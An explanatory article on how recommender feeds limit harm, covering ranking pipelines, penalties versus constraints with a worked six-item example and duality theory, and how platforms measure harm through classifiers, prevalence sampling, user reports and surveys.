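# How deployed recommender systems limit harm: penalties, constraints and launch rules, and what they teach about AI assistants trained on user feedback

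## How a feed is ranked and where a harm limit can be placed

A recommender system is software that selects items from a large collection and orders them for a particular person, usually without a typed query. Recommender systems produce the feeds on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, and the suggestions on music and film services. Their operators order items mostly by how likely the person is to watch, like, share or otherwise respond. They also try to keep the software from spreading self-harm content, spam and falsehoods, and from deepening habits the person wants to break. Developers of AI assistants face a related problem because they train assistants partly on what users rate highly.

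The industry calls these countable responses engagement. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023), a survey by academics and employees of Meta, Google, Spotify and other organisations, defines engagement as user behaviour that occurs in the normal use of a platform and that someone believes is correlated with value to the user, the platform or anyone else. That belief can be wrong, and most efforts to limit harm start from the cases where it is.

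### One request, from the stock of posts to the screen

X publishes much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so a request there is unusually easy to follow. According to the documentation issued with its May release (X, 2026), the server first looks up a person's recent likes, replies and reposts and the accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, taking recent posts by followed accounts from memory and using a retrieval model to find posts by strangers. The model turns the person's history into a list of numbers, does the same for the posts, and picks the posts whose numbers match best. Retrieval is deliberately rough and fast. On a large platform, it cuts perhaps billions of items down to a few hundred or a few thousand, according to Stray and colleagues.

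Filters then drop duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and anything from an account they have blocked or muted. For each remaining post, a neural network estimates the probability that the person will take each of fifteen actions, including a like, a reply, a long look, a block, a mute or a report. The post's ranking score is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight. The weights are positive for likes, reposts and shares but negative for blocks, mutes and reports, so a post that will probably annoy this reader ranks lower.

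Facebook's feed works similarly but has more parts. Meta lists thousands of input signals and over 100 prediction models, including ones that predict how likely a person is to comment on a post and whether they would call it worth their time in a survey. Other models estimate whether a post is problematic and should reach fewer people.

Ordering by score alone can fill a page with near-copies, so many systems re-rank the top items by comparing them with one another and adjusting the order. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. Facebook makes it less likely that several posts from one group or page appear in a row. After re-ranking, X runs a final check for deleted posts, spam, violence and gore.

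After each request, the platform logs what it showed and what the person did, then uses those reactions to train the next version of its models. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, point out that small distortions can compound in this loop. People cannot click on an item they were never shown, so a lack of clicks may reflect a lack of exposure rather than a lack of interest. Retraining shifts what people see even when nothing else changes. At YouTube, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, report that such a retraining of the production model typically moves one of the metrics they watch by 0.8%.

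This cascade of retrieval, scoring and re-ranking has been the common industrial design for about a decade, but some companies are now replacing parts of it with generative models. *TGR* (2026), a paper from Tencent, describes models that produce a whole page of recommendations at once. Each new model replaces a particular stage, and the engineers leave the existing safety filters in place around it. A model that generates the page in one pass may have no separate sum from which an engineer could subtract a penalty for harm. In that case, the limit has to enter through the model's training or the surrounding filters. Tencent's page-generating model already includes variety in its training objective.

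### The test that decides what ships

Before a platform adopts a change, it normally runs an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version, others keep the old one, and analysts compare the two groups' averages. Because users are assigned at random, a difference larger than chance would produce is the effect of the change. For example, *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports 1.41% more active users in a test at the streaming service Yandex Music, where a single model replaced a cascade with more than 15 candidate generators.

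The length of a launch experiment can change its result. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with staff of seven platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) put the typical length at one to two weeks. They also describe two cases in which a two-week test would have counted against quality measures but a longer one reversed the result. YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active, with impressions up by around 0.4%, but after two years they were less active.

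### Why platforms optimize for engagement

Platforms rely on engagement data partly because they have so much of it. Stray and colleagues estimate that platforms have many orders of magnitude more data on scrolls, pauses and taps than survey answers or labels from paid raters. Engagement data also arrives within seconds, soon enough to train a model that night or decide a two-week test, whereas a change in someone's well-being may take months to appear.

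Platforms also have a financial reason to rank for engagement, though the link between engagement and revenue is not always direct. De Pasquale and colleagues state that recommender systems earn their profit by increasing engagement, and Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, places the ranked feed at the core of Twitter's business. But a subscription service needs people to renew, not necessarily to click, and even platforms funded by advertising often choose the ads with a separate system that has its own objective.

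Ranking keeps people on the platform. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months, according to evidence assembled by Cunningham and colleagues. The comparison group had the full production feed, including its quality terms and diversity rules. The drop therefore measures the effect of ranking as a whole, and engagement prediction accounts for some unknown part of it.

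Engagement is a worse guide to what people value. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm put first for each of 806 users with the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users answered questions about every tweet. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the user's political opponents (by 0.24). Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked.

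*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely mechanism. The study compared the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024 with the values they reported in a questionnaire, and found that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values. Replies seem to drive this, because people often reply to what angers them and the algorithm appeared to learn more from replies than from more common actions. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The study is observational, so it cannot prove that the reply signal caused the mismatch. However, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, also called the reply predictor the largest contributor to ragebait. Bier said that X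 had since given it a fifteenfold boost for friends' posts and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but gave no data for the reduction.

X is also changing which behaviour it predicts. In October 2026 Elon Musk said the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). This may favour long reads over quarrels. But viewing time is still a form of engagement, and compulsive users also spend a lot of time viewing.

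A workable alternative is to ask people what they want. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments with 141 and 250 participants in which people set weights on their own values and got feeds that differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones. But stated wishes are an imperfect guide too. When Milli and colleagues simulated a feed built on them, anger and partisanship fell, but the share of posts agreeing with the reader's existing views may have risen.

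### Harm, integrity and wellbeing

Platforms use overlapping names for the things they try to limit. A practical way to separate them is by what an operator must know before acting.

A harm limit concerns what an item may do to the person who sees it. Self-harm content is the standard example. The viewer matters as much as the item. Stray and colleagues give the harder case of dieting videos, which are harmless to most people but possibly dangerous to someone with an eating disorder, who may be the one asking for them. They leave open whether a platform that can infer the disorder may, or even must, override the request.

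An integrity limit applies to items that break a platform's rules, such as misinformation, spam or hate speech. Whether an item breaks the rules does not depend on who sees it, so one judgment applies to every viewer. That judgment can be hard to make, and people disagree about what counts as hate speech. Much self-harm content also breaks the rules, which is one reason people confuse the two kinds of limit.

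A wellbeing limit depends on how a person uses the feed, because labels on individual items can miss the problem. Someone still scrolling at two in the morning may have watched only cooking videos, none of which would be labelled harmful. The operator would need to know the time, the length of the session and ideally whether the person wanted to stop. Meta already lists the time of day and the frequency and duration of a person's activity among its ranking signals. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who gave up social media for a while, or who could set limits on their future screen time, used it less afterwards. This is evidence that part of heavy use is a failure of self-control. They add that personalized ranking may not be the cause, since researchers have found broadcast television habit-forming in the same sense.

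### Five places where a limit can act

An operator can apply a limit to the candidate pool, the ranking score, the weights, the sequence of items shown, or the decision to launch a change.

Filtering the candidate pool is the bluntest way to limit harm, because each item is either in or out. Before ranking begins, Facebook leaves out posts it has flagged for violating its Community Standards. X's check for spam and gore has much the same effect at the end of the process. An eligibility filter is a milder version that keeps an item out of recommendations but leaves it on the platform. Any of these filters can keep a recognized item out of every feed, but none can catch harmful items that haven't been recognized.

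For doubtful material, operators subtract from the ranking score a penalty that grows with the predicted harm. This moves the item down the page, which the industry calls demotion. X's negative weights on predicted blocks and reports look similar, but they lower items that the reader is likely to object to, and a person who seeks out dieting videos will probably not object to them. A penalty cannot guarantee that an item stays out of sight, because high enough predicted engagement will outweigh it.

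The weights determine how large the penalty is relative to everything else in the sum. Platforms change them often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes, and Bier's account of the reply predictor suggests how much a single weight can affect the ranking. At YouTube, Chang and colleagues have automated part of the tuning with software that regularly searches for the smallest weights that keep chosen metrics above a threshold, or guardrail. Adjusting the weights can keep an average across all users near a chosen level while the underlying models change, but it cannot control how the harm is distributed, so a few people may receive most of it.

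The sequence of items needs separate treatment because a model can score each item without considering the others. X's ranking model does this, which makes scores consistent and reusable, but it also gives the tenth bleak video on a page the same score as it would alone. X's rule on repeated authors and Facebook's rule on repeated pages act later, on the sequence, though both companies present them as ways to add variety. A rule on the sequence can break up a run of items that are each acceptable alone, but it cannot control how long a person keeps scrolling.

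Finally, a harm limit can be placed on the launch decision. Stray and colleagues describe teams that limit how far later product changes may lower a protected metric. When a protective change lowers engagement, they report, the people responsible for each metric negotiate. A launch rule can block a new version that makes a measured harm worse. It cannot undo harm that the current version already causes, or catch harm that nobody measures or that takes longer than the test to appear.

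## Penalties and constraints: the mathematics, with a worked example

An operator can write a harm limit as a constraint, which sets the most harm a feed may contain, or as a penalty, which sets how much extra engagement is required for each unit of harm. Under some conditions the two select the same feed, but for a single page of recommendations they often select different ones. A penalty can also stop working when engineers retrain the models it is used with.

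### From a limit to a price

Write x for a possible feed, E(x) for its expected engagement and H(x) for its expected harm, both as the platform's models predict them. With a harm budget b, the constrained problem is:

maximize E(x) subject to H(x) ≤ b

The penalized problem has a harm weight λ, zero or larger, in place of the budget:

maximize E(x) − λH(x)

The penalized version is much easier to compute. If engagement and harm add up over the items on the page, software can subtract λ times each item's harm from its engagement and sort the results. Under a constraint, whether one item fits depends on which others are there, so the software has to compare whole feeds. *Scaling up Ranking under Constraints for Live Recommendations* (Tkachenko, Dhaouadi and Jedidi, 2022) puts the time available for computing a ranking at about 50 milliseconds and describes exact ranking under constraints as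 intractable. Engineers therefore have good reason to look for a λ that keeps harm within the constraint's limit.

The link between the two problems is a function called the Lagrangian:

L(x, λ) = E(x) − λ(H(x) − b)

For a fixed λ, the term λb is the same for every feed, so the feed with the highest L also has the highest penalized score.

A feed that maximizes a penalized score is the best one available at its level of harm. Suppose x* maximizes E − λH, and another feed x is no more harmful. Then E(x) is at most E(x*) − λ(H(x*) − H(x)), which is at most E(x*). Everett published this argument in 1963, in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*. It doesn't require smooth curves and works for any objective over any set of options. Everett called the method "fail-safe" because whatever it finds is a true solution, but it may find none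 at the harm level the operator wanted. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, observe that for many practical problems no suitable λ exists.

The Lagrangian also gives an upper limit on E(x) for feeds within the budget. For such a feed, H(x) − b is zero or negative, so L(x, λ) is at least E(x). The highest L over all feeds is therefore at least as large as the constrained optimum. Each λ gives an upper limit, and the lowest is the most informative. If the lowest limit equals the constrained optimum, strong duality holds; if it is higher, the difference is called the duality gap. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, note that strong duality usually holds for convex problems. Roughly, a problem is convex if any blend of two permitted options is also permitted and does at least as well as the same blend of their results. Choosing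 three whole items is not a convex problem, because there is no feed halfway between two others.

Without a gap, λ is the rate at which the best achievable engagement changes with the budget. Loosening b by 0.01 raises it by about 0.01 × λ. Economists call this rate a shadow price. For a feed, it is the engagement given up per unit of harm avoided. If the most engaging feed already fits well within the budget, λ is zero, because loosening the budget would not increase engagement.

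### Six items and three places

Suppose a platform has six candidate items and room to show three. Each item has a predicted engagement, in minutes, and a predicted probability of being harmful. The harm of a feed is the expected number of harmful items in it, and the harm budget is 0.25.

| Item | Engagement | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.30 |
| B | 9 | 0.02 |
| C | 8 | 0.20 |
| D | 7 | 0.01 |
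| E | 6 | 0.02 |
| F | 5 | 0.00 |

Without a harm limit, the platform shows ABC, which has engagement of 27 and harm of 0.52, about twice the budget. Item A exceeds the budget by itself, so no feed within the limit can include it. Of the ten feeds without A, BCD is the constrained optimum, with engagement of 24 and harm of 0.23.

If we drop the budget and raise λ from zero, C falls below D once λ passes 1/0.19, or about 5.3, where 8 − 0.20λ equals 7 − 0.01λ. A falls below E once λ passes 4/0.28, or about 14.3, where 10 − 0.30λ equals 6 − 0.02λ.

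| Harm weight λ | Feed | Engagement | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5.3 | ABC | 27 | 0.52 |
| 5.3 to 14.3 | ABD | 26 | 0.33 |
| 14.3 to 50 | BDE | 22 | 0.05 |
| above 50 | BDF | 21 | 0.03 |

No value of λ produces the page BCD. Item C would have to outrank both A, which requires a λ above 20, and E, which requires a λ below 11.1. An operator with a fixed penalty is left with ABD, which exceeds the budget by 0.08, or BDE, which leaves four-fifths of the budget unused and earns 2 less than BCD.

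The reason is easier to see on a graph with each feed's harm on the horizontal axis and its engagement on the vertical axis. A penalty selects the feed that a straight line of slope λ touches first as it moves down from above. BCD has a harm of 0.23 and an engagement of 24, which puts it below the line joining BDE and ABD, whose height at that harm is 24.57. A descending line of any slope therefore touches another feed first, so no penalty selects BCD.

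Such dents also occur when the options vary smoothly. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of minimizing cos x while keeping sin x below some limit between 0 and 1, with x anywhere from 0 to π/2. The solution is the x at which sin x equals the limit. A penalty coefficient below 1 gives x = π/2, as if there were no limit, and a coefficient above 1 gives x = 0, the most cautious answer. At exactly 1, the two extremes tie. They conclude that a fixed penalty can reach only the points of a trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, the outline with the dents bridged over. Checking for a dent near the desired limit would require solving the constrained problem first.

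Some recommender problems have no such dents. The method in *Personal-Agent Mediated Recommendation with Cross-Platform User History* (2026) distributes continuous weights subject to a minimum average value. If the average already meets the minimum, λ is zero. Otherwise exactly one λ brings the average to the minimum, and a one-dimensional search can find it because the average rises smoothly as λ increases. The same search on the six items would converge on λ = 14.29, where harm drops from 0.33 to 0.05 without passing through 0.25.

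At exactly that value of λ, ABD and BDE have equal penalized scores, so the sort could return either one. Tkachenko and colleagues describe a similar tie in a four-item example, where one of the tied rankings satisfies the constraint and the other violates it. They break the tie by making λ very slightly larger, which selects the compliant ranking. In their example, that ranking is also the constrained optimum. With the six items, the same change selects BDE, which is within the limit but scores 2 less than the constrained optimum.

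### Spreading the budget over many requests

The gap closes if the budget applies to the average over many requests. Suppose the platform shows ABD on a randomly chosen share p of requests and BDE on the rest. Average harm equals the budget when 0.33p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.25, which gives p = 5/7, or about 71%. Average engagement is then 24.86, compared with 24 for BCD. The 24.86 equals the lowest ceiling that the Lagrangian gives for this budget, so no other mixture within the budget can have higher average engagement.

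The penalty weight in this mixture is λ = 14.29. Moving a request from ABD to BDE lowers engagement by 4 units and harm by 0.28 units, and 4/0.28 is 14.29. If the operator loosens the harm budget by 0.01, to 0.26, the share of ABD rises to 75% and average engagement rises by 0.14, to 25. When every page has to meet the budget, the same change doesn't raise engagement, because BCD remains the best choice until the budget reaches 0.33. Engagement then jumps from 24 to 26.

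Brooks and Geoffrion worked out the general form of this trick. If we assign probabilities to all the options instead of choosing one, the problem becomes a linear program, a standard type that computers solve reliably. With m constraints, a solution needs at most m + 1 options, so with one harm budget it needs at most two feeds.

The platform doesn't need randomness if it has several requests. Out of seven identical requests, it can show ABD five times and BDE twice. Total harm is then 1.75, exactly the budget for seven requests, and total engagement is 174, or 24.86 per request. A million requests don't divide evenly by seven, but with the best whole-number split between the two feeds, total engagement is less than three units below the ceiling.

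The Shapley–Folkman theorem extends the argument to requests that differ from one another. Each request has its own set of achievable combinations of harm and engagement, usually with dents. Averaging many such sets makes the dents shallower, as *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints* (2014) explains. *An Approximate Shapley-Folkman Theorem* (2017) reports that Aubin and Ekeland used the theorem in 1976 to show that the duality gap vanishes as the number of separate terms grows, provided that the number of constraints stays bounded and no term is too far from convex. *Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman* (2024) explains that the bound on the gap depends on the number of constraints, not the number of terms. One budget shared by millions of requests is therefore easy to handle, and one λ can serve them all. A separate budget for each user is harder, because the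 number of constraints then grows with the number of users.

LinkedIn has used this approach on live traffic. *Constrained Optimization for Homepage Relevance* (Agarwal, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) describes a homepage slot that could show one of several promotional boxes, such as an invitation to import an address book. The system maximized clicks while guaranteeing some boxes a minimum number of views or clicks. The mathematics is the same as for limiting harm, although this system had nothing to do with harm. Solving the problem directly for hundreds of millions of users was infeasible, so the team computed one multiplier per constraint from samples of traffic. When a person arrived, the server used the multipliers to calculate a probability for each box and drew one at random. Among active users, the version with click guarantees raised the click rate by 51.3% over the hand-written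 rules it replaced.

Even the right multiplier does not fully determine what the system should do. At λ = 14.29 the two feeds have equal scores, so the scores alone can't show that the split should be 71 to 29. LinkedIn's engineers resolved this kind of ambiguity by adding a small term that pulls the probabilities towards an even spread, so that the multipliers determine every probability uniquely. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) found the same difficulty in a problem with no duality gap. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in another. The solution is to choose between the available moves with equal probability, but no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that the agent learns to do this. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let the weights keep changing while the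 agent operates, so that it switches between policies and meets the limits over the long run. Some production recommenders also reset their own weights, though partly for other reasons.

Randomizing is legitimate only if the limit applies to average harm, because on 71% of requests the person gets a page with 0.33 of harm, well above the stated 0.25. De Pasquale and colleagues make a similar distinction for fairness, between a requirement on each recommendation and one over a longer period. They favour the longer period because strict rules at every step may greatly reduce short-term engagement. That choice is harder to justify for harm, since an average can hide the people who keep getting the worse page.

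### Why a fixed penalty drifts

With λ at 15, just above the value at which E overtakes A, the feed is BDE and its harm is 0.05. If engineers then retrain the engagement model and the new version predicts 1.5 times as much engagement for every item, A's score rises from 5.5 to 10.5, while E's rises only from 5.7 to 8.7. The items, the harm predictions and λ are unchanged, but A replaces E, the feed becomes ABD, and harm rises to 0.33.

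Multiplying every engagement prediction by 1.5 has the same effect on the ranking as dividing λ by 1.5. The old weight of 15 now works like a weight of 10, and the operator would have to raise it to 22.5 to restore the previous balance. The constrained optimum is still BCD, because the budget is in units of harm and does not depend on the scale of engagement.

A factor of 1.5 is large, but at λ = 15 a rise of just over 5% would have been enough to change the feed. Chang and colleagues' figure for YouTube suggests that the changes from a single retraining are usually smaller, but they can accumulate over many retrainings. Since the feed changes at a different point for each request, average harm on a large platform would probably rise gradually, which makes the drift harder to notice. A new positive term in the ranking score could have the same effect, as could a harm classifier that starts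 giving lower probabilities.

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own. It sets the weight of one quantity relative to others that may have different units, so a value that suits one model or task may fail on another. In one experiment, they trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude, and none hit the 70% target. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they instead let the coefficient adjust during training, 15 of the 20 adjustment speeds they tried hit the target. Accuracy was then 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed coefficient that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer grid might have found a fixed coefficient that worked, so the experiment shows only that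 tuning is laborious.

They also argue that constraints improve accountability, which matters more for a platform than the effort of tuning. Raising b from 0.25 to 0.33 openly changes a stated limit, whereas lowering λ can have the same effect on what people see while looking like routine tuning.

There is still a reasonable case for penalties. Ramirez and colleagues recommend them for soft preferences and for proxies that have no clear threshold, as predicted harm often is. A page with 0.26 of predicted harm is hardly worse than one with 0.24, yet a strict constraint with its limit between them rejects the first and accepts the second, however much more engaging the first is. A constraint that holds on training data may also fail on new data. At LinkedIn, a replay of logged traffic gave one of the boxes exactly the 7% of views it was due. Online, it got between 2.4% and 3.1%, mainly because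 it often had no content to display, which the optimization had not accounted for.

### Where the budget and the harm scores come from

The harm budget b is an input to the equations, which can be used to calculate how much each choice of b lowers the objective. In the six-item example, with the budget applied on average, tightening it lowers the objective by 5.3 per unit of harm avoided at a budget of 0.40, 14.3 at 0.25 and 50 at 0.04. Whether the reduction in harm justifies that loss is a judgment about people's welfare and the company's income. The calculation is the same whether executives, regulators or users make that judgment.

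LinkedIn's managers found it easier to say how much traffic each box should get than how much a click on one box was worth relative to a click on another. This favors budgets over weights, since people seem better able to reason about levels. But Agarwal and colleagues based the levels on the system they were replacing, with some tolerance. For instance, a box might have to keep at least 95% of its current views. This was sensible for a company that wanted to avoid disrupting its own products, but a team that set a harm budget the same way would be treating the current level of harm as acceptable.

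The other input is the set of harm estimates. Errors in these are worse than a badly chosen budget because the system's own checks may miss them. Suppose the harm classifier gives every item two-thirds of its true probability. ABD then has an estimated harm of 0.22 and becomes the constrained optimum. It meets the constraint according to the platform's figures, but its true harm is 0.33.

Accurate scores for each item can still leave out some of the harm. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, model a platform that never recommends anything harmful. A person either clicks a recommendation, with probability p, or ignores the page and finds something elsewhere, which is harmful with probability q. The penalized objective is p − λ(1 − p)q. If the person's tastes are fixed, q is constant and the objective always rises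 with p, so the ranking that gets the most clicks is best for every penalty weight λ.

The answer changes when recommendations can shift a person's tastes, and therefore q. In tests that combined real film data with simulated behaviour, ranking methods that accounted for this shift performed up to 77% better than the baselines at combining clicks with low harm. A budget on the harm of the items shown would not have helped, because in this model that harm is always zero, even when the feed makes people more likely to seek out harmful material elsewhere.

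## How harm is measured well enough to optimize against

To apply a penalty or a constraint, a platform needs a number for the harm in each item, which nobody can observe directly. Platforms estimate it from users' complaints, survey answers, and the output of software trained on human judgments. Each source misses harm that another can catch, and each tends to become less accurate once a ranking system uses it.

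### Classifiers and the labels behind them

A harm classifier is a model that estimates the probability that an item belongs to a harmful category. It learns from examples labelled by people, usually paid raters who apply the platform's written policy. Once trained, it can score every new post, which no team of raters could do. Meta's list of signals for Facebook's feed includes whether a post probably contains nudity or graphic violence, how many confirmed violations the account has, and how much of the post is identical to other posts.

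A classifier trained this way predicts how a rater would apply the policy, which is not always what users experience as harm. Cunningham and colleagues give harassment as an example. Classifiers make mistakes, and platforms and users may define harassment differently. Much also depends on facts outside the post. "See you at school tomorrow" can be friendly or a threat, depending on the relationship between the two people. More careful labelling would reduce the mistakes but wouldn't supply the missing context.

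Human judgments also arrive late. In *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak cite an audit in which more than 70% of moderation decisions on YouTube and Pinterest came over 30 days after the content was created. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop expected generative AI to make labelling cheaper and faster. That would help with the delay, but a language model shown only the post lacks the same context as a human rater shown only the post.

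### A million items, a thousand of them harmful

Because harmful items are rare, even a good classifier is wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose 1,000 of a million items are harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of them (its recall) but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless items (its false-positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
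| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged posts are harmful, so the classifier's precision is 8%. A platform that removed everything flagged would delete 11 harmless posts for each harmful one. That is worthwhile only if leaving up a harmful post does more than 11 times as much damage as deleting a harmless one, which may be true of instructions for suicide but is hardly true of clickbait. For nine in ten removals to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

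One solution is to have people check the flagged posts, since reviewing 10,890 posts is far easier than reviewing a million. Another is to run the classifier on a pool with a higher share of harmful posts, such as those that users report. If 10% of reported posts are harmful, 91% of the ones the same classifier flags would be harmful. The real figure would probably be lower, because harmless posts that attract reports tend to resemble harmful ones. According to Cunningham and colleagues, LinkedIn similarly uses reports to decide which posts its human reviewers see first.

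Mistakes do less damage with demotion than with removal. A wrongly demoted post loses some of its audience but stays on the platform, and the penalty can scale with the probability of harm, so an item with an 8% chance of being harmful loses 0.08λ from its ranking score. This works only if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 8% of the items given a probability of 8% are harmful. Even then, demotion in this example reduces the reach of 9,990 harmless posts, and their creators may never find out why.

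Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, describe a Meta video feed that demotes videos on weaker evidence than it requires to promote them. A model predicts the probability that a person would say they are likely to return for similar posts. A video gets a boost only if that probability is above 0.76, where 80% of the positive predictions are correct. It loses points if the probability is below 0.38, where only 60% of the negative predictions are correct, and it loses more as the probability gets lower. Videos in between keep their original score. Even 60% is far better than 8%, mainly because videos that people don't care to see again are much more common than harmful ones.

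### Counting harmful views

Platforms often publish how much content they removed, but this is a poor guide to how much harm people saw. Facebook removed 6.8 million pieces of content in the first quarter of 2025 for breaking its rules on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, and found 98.9% of them through its own detection. In *Measuring Risk*, a comparison of European risk assessments with American court documents, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) ask whether 6.8 million is a lot or a little. The 98.9% doesn't answer this, because it is a share of only what Facebook removed. If the classifier in the example triggered every removal, the equivalent figure would be 100%, even though 100 harmful items would still be on the platform.

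A more informative measure is prevalence, the share of all views that go to harmful content. A platform estimates it by sampling views at random and having raters label what people saw. A post with a million views is far more likely to enter the sample than a post with ten, so the estimate reflects exposure. The sample also includes harmful items that the classifier missed, so it can be used to check the classifier.

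Measuring rare harm precisely takes a lot of labelling. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 views contains about ten harmful ones, and the 95% margin of error is about 0.06 percentage points, so the estimate could easily be 0.05% or 0.15%. Narrowing that margin to a tenth of the true value takes about 384,000 labelled views. An A/B test with an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in prevalence would need roughly 1.5 million in each group. Platforms can reduce the number of labels needed by sampling more heavily from items with high classifier scores and then reweighting the results. But harmful items with low scores remain rare in the sample, and each one moves the estimate a lot.

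Raters' mistakes also distort the estimate more when harm is rare. If raters wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless views as harmful, a true prevalence of 0.1% will look like 0.6%. Having a second rater check every view marked harmful would remove most of this error and add little work.

Prevalence can also differ widely between groups of users. Chapman and Steinberg quote an internal Meta presentation, which plaintiffs cite in a court filing. According to the presentation, prevalence was more than twice as high for teenagers as for the average user in three categories: bullying and harassment, suicide and self-injury, and violence and incitement. A platform could therefore meet a limit on overall prevalence while teenagers saw twice the permitted level.

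### Reports and "Not Interested"

Users can complain about an item by reporting it, hiding it or tapping a button such as "Not Interested". These signals are easy to collect and come from the person affected, but only from people who choose to give them. The thumbs-up buttons of AI assistants have the same problem.

Instagram introduced its "Not Interested" control in January 2023, but very few people used it. From November 2023 to April 2024, about one user in 3,450 (0.029%) did, according to Meta data in a plaintiffs' expert report that Chapman and Steinberg cite.

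A signal this rare is a weak basis for a constraint. Suppose a platform gives each of two versions to a million people, and the new version really reduces the number who tap by 10%. The expected count falls from 290 to 261, but chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one test in five. Very large tests can detect small changes despite this noise. In their 14-day experiment, Bakhshi and colleagues measured a 2.6% fall in "Not Interested" taps, give or take 1.3%.

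The absence of a tap is also hard to interpret, and more users wouldn't change that. Someone who never taps may be content, unaware of the button or too absorbed to stop scrolling. The platform could also meet a limit on taps by making the button harder to find.

Interface design strongly affects such counts. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document reporting that 0.72% of people turned on an option to hide like counts when it was off by default, but 35% left it on when it was on by default. One platform in their workshop had increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold. Tubefilter's *Meta's TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) reports that Facebook began promoting a "Not Interested" button for its short videos in October 2025. Taps on that button could therefore rise without the videos getting any worse.

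Some users also abuse complaints by reporting posts to silence an opponent. Cunningham and colleagues describe platforms that cap the influence of reports or give each user a trust score. Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak cite transparency data showing that YouTube removes only about 37% of the videos that users flag. Users may have flagged some of the rest maliciously, but some may have upset someone without breaking a rule, and YouTube may have left others up by mistake.

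Rare complaints are more useful as training data. In a 2022 analysis, Facebook found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Its engineers trained a model on signals such as taps on the X in a post's corner to predict which posts each person would dislike. When the ranking used these predictions, a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of what Facebook called viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

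### Asking people

A survey can reach people who would never look for a feedback button, because the platform chooses whom to ask and about which item. The question determines what the survey measures, and it isn't always harm. For example, the Chinese video app Kuaishou asks whether people are satisfied with a video, and Meta asks Facebook Reels users how well a video matches their interests.

TikTok comes closer with a survey that asks whether a video is suitable for the platform (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024, *USM*). People who answer "no" or "only for 18+" then pick a reason, such as sexual, hateful or violent content. "Uninteresting" is also on the list, so the overall rate of "inappropriate" answers mixes boredom with harm, and the separate reasons are more informative.

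Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change the answers. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had often found large differences between answers to whether a post makes you angry and whether it would make people angry. A platform can also search for a harmless-sounding question whose answers justify a demotion it already wants to make. Former Facebook employees say that the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation.

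The timing of the question also matters. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched at least seven seconds or half of the video, so it collects no answers about videos that people swipe away at once. In Bakhshi and colleagues' study, the question could follow any video, including one the person had skipped.

Other surveys cover a period of use. In its TRIPS survey, Meta asked people on Facebook and Instagram whether they had experienced bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. Such surveys can detect a harassment campaign in which no single message breaks a rule. They can also measure how bad the experience was. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram found that recent product changes had reduced the reported severity of bullying but not how often people reported it.

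The results can differ greatly from prevalence. In Verasight's *How often people see unwanted or harmful content while scrolling* (2026), 52% of 1,000 American adults said they came across unwanted or emotionally harmful material on short-video platforms at least sometimes. The question is broad, but a figure this high is possible even when prevalence is low. At a prevalence of 0.1%, someone who watches 300 videos a day has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one harmful video in a week.

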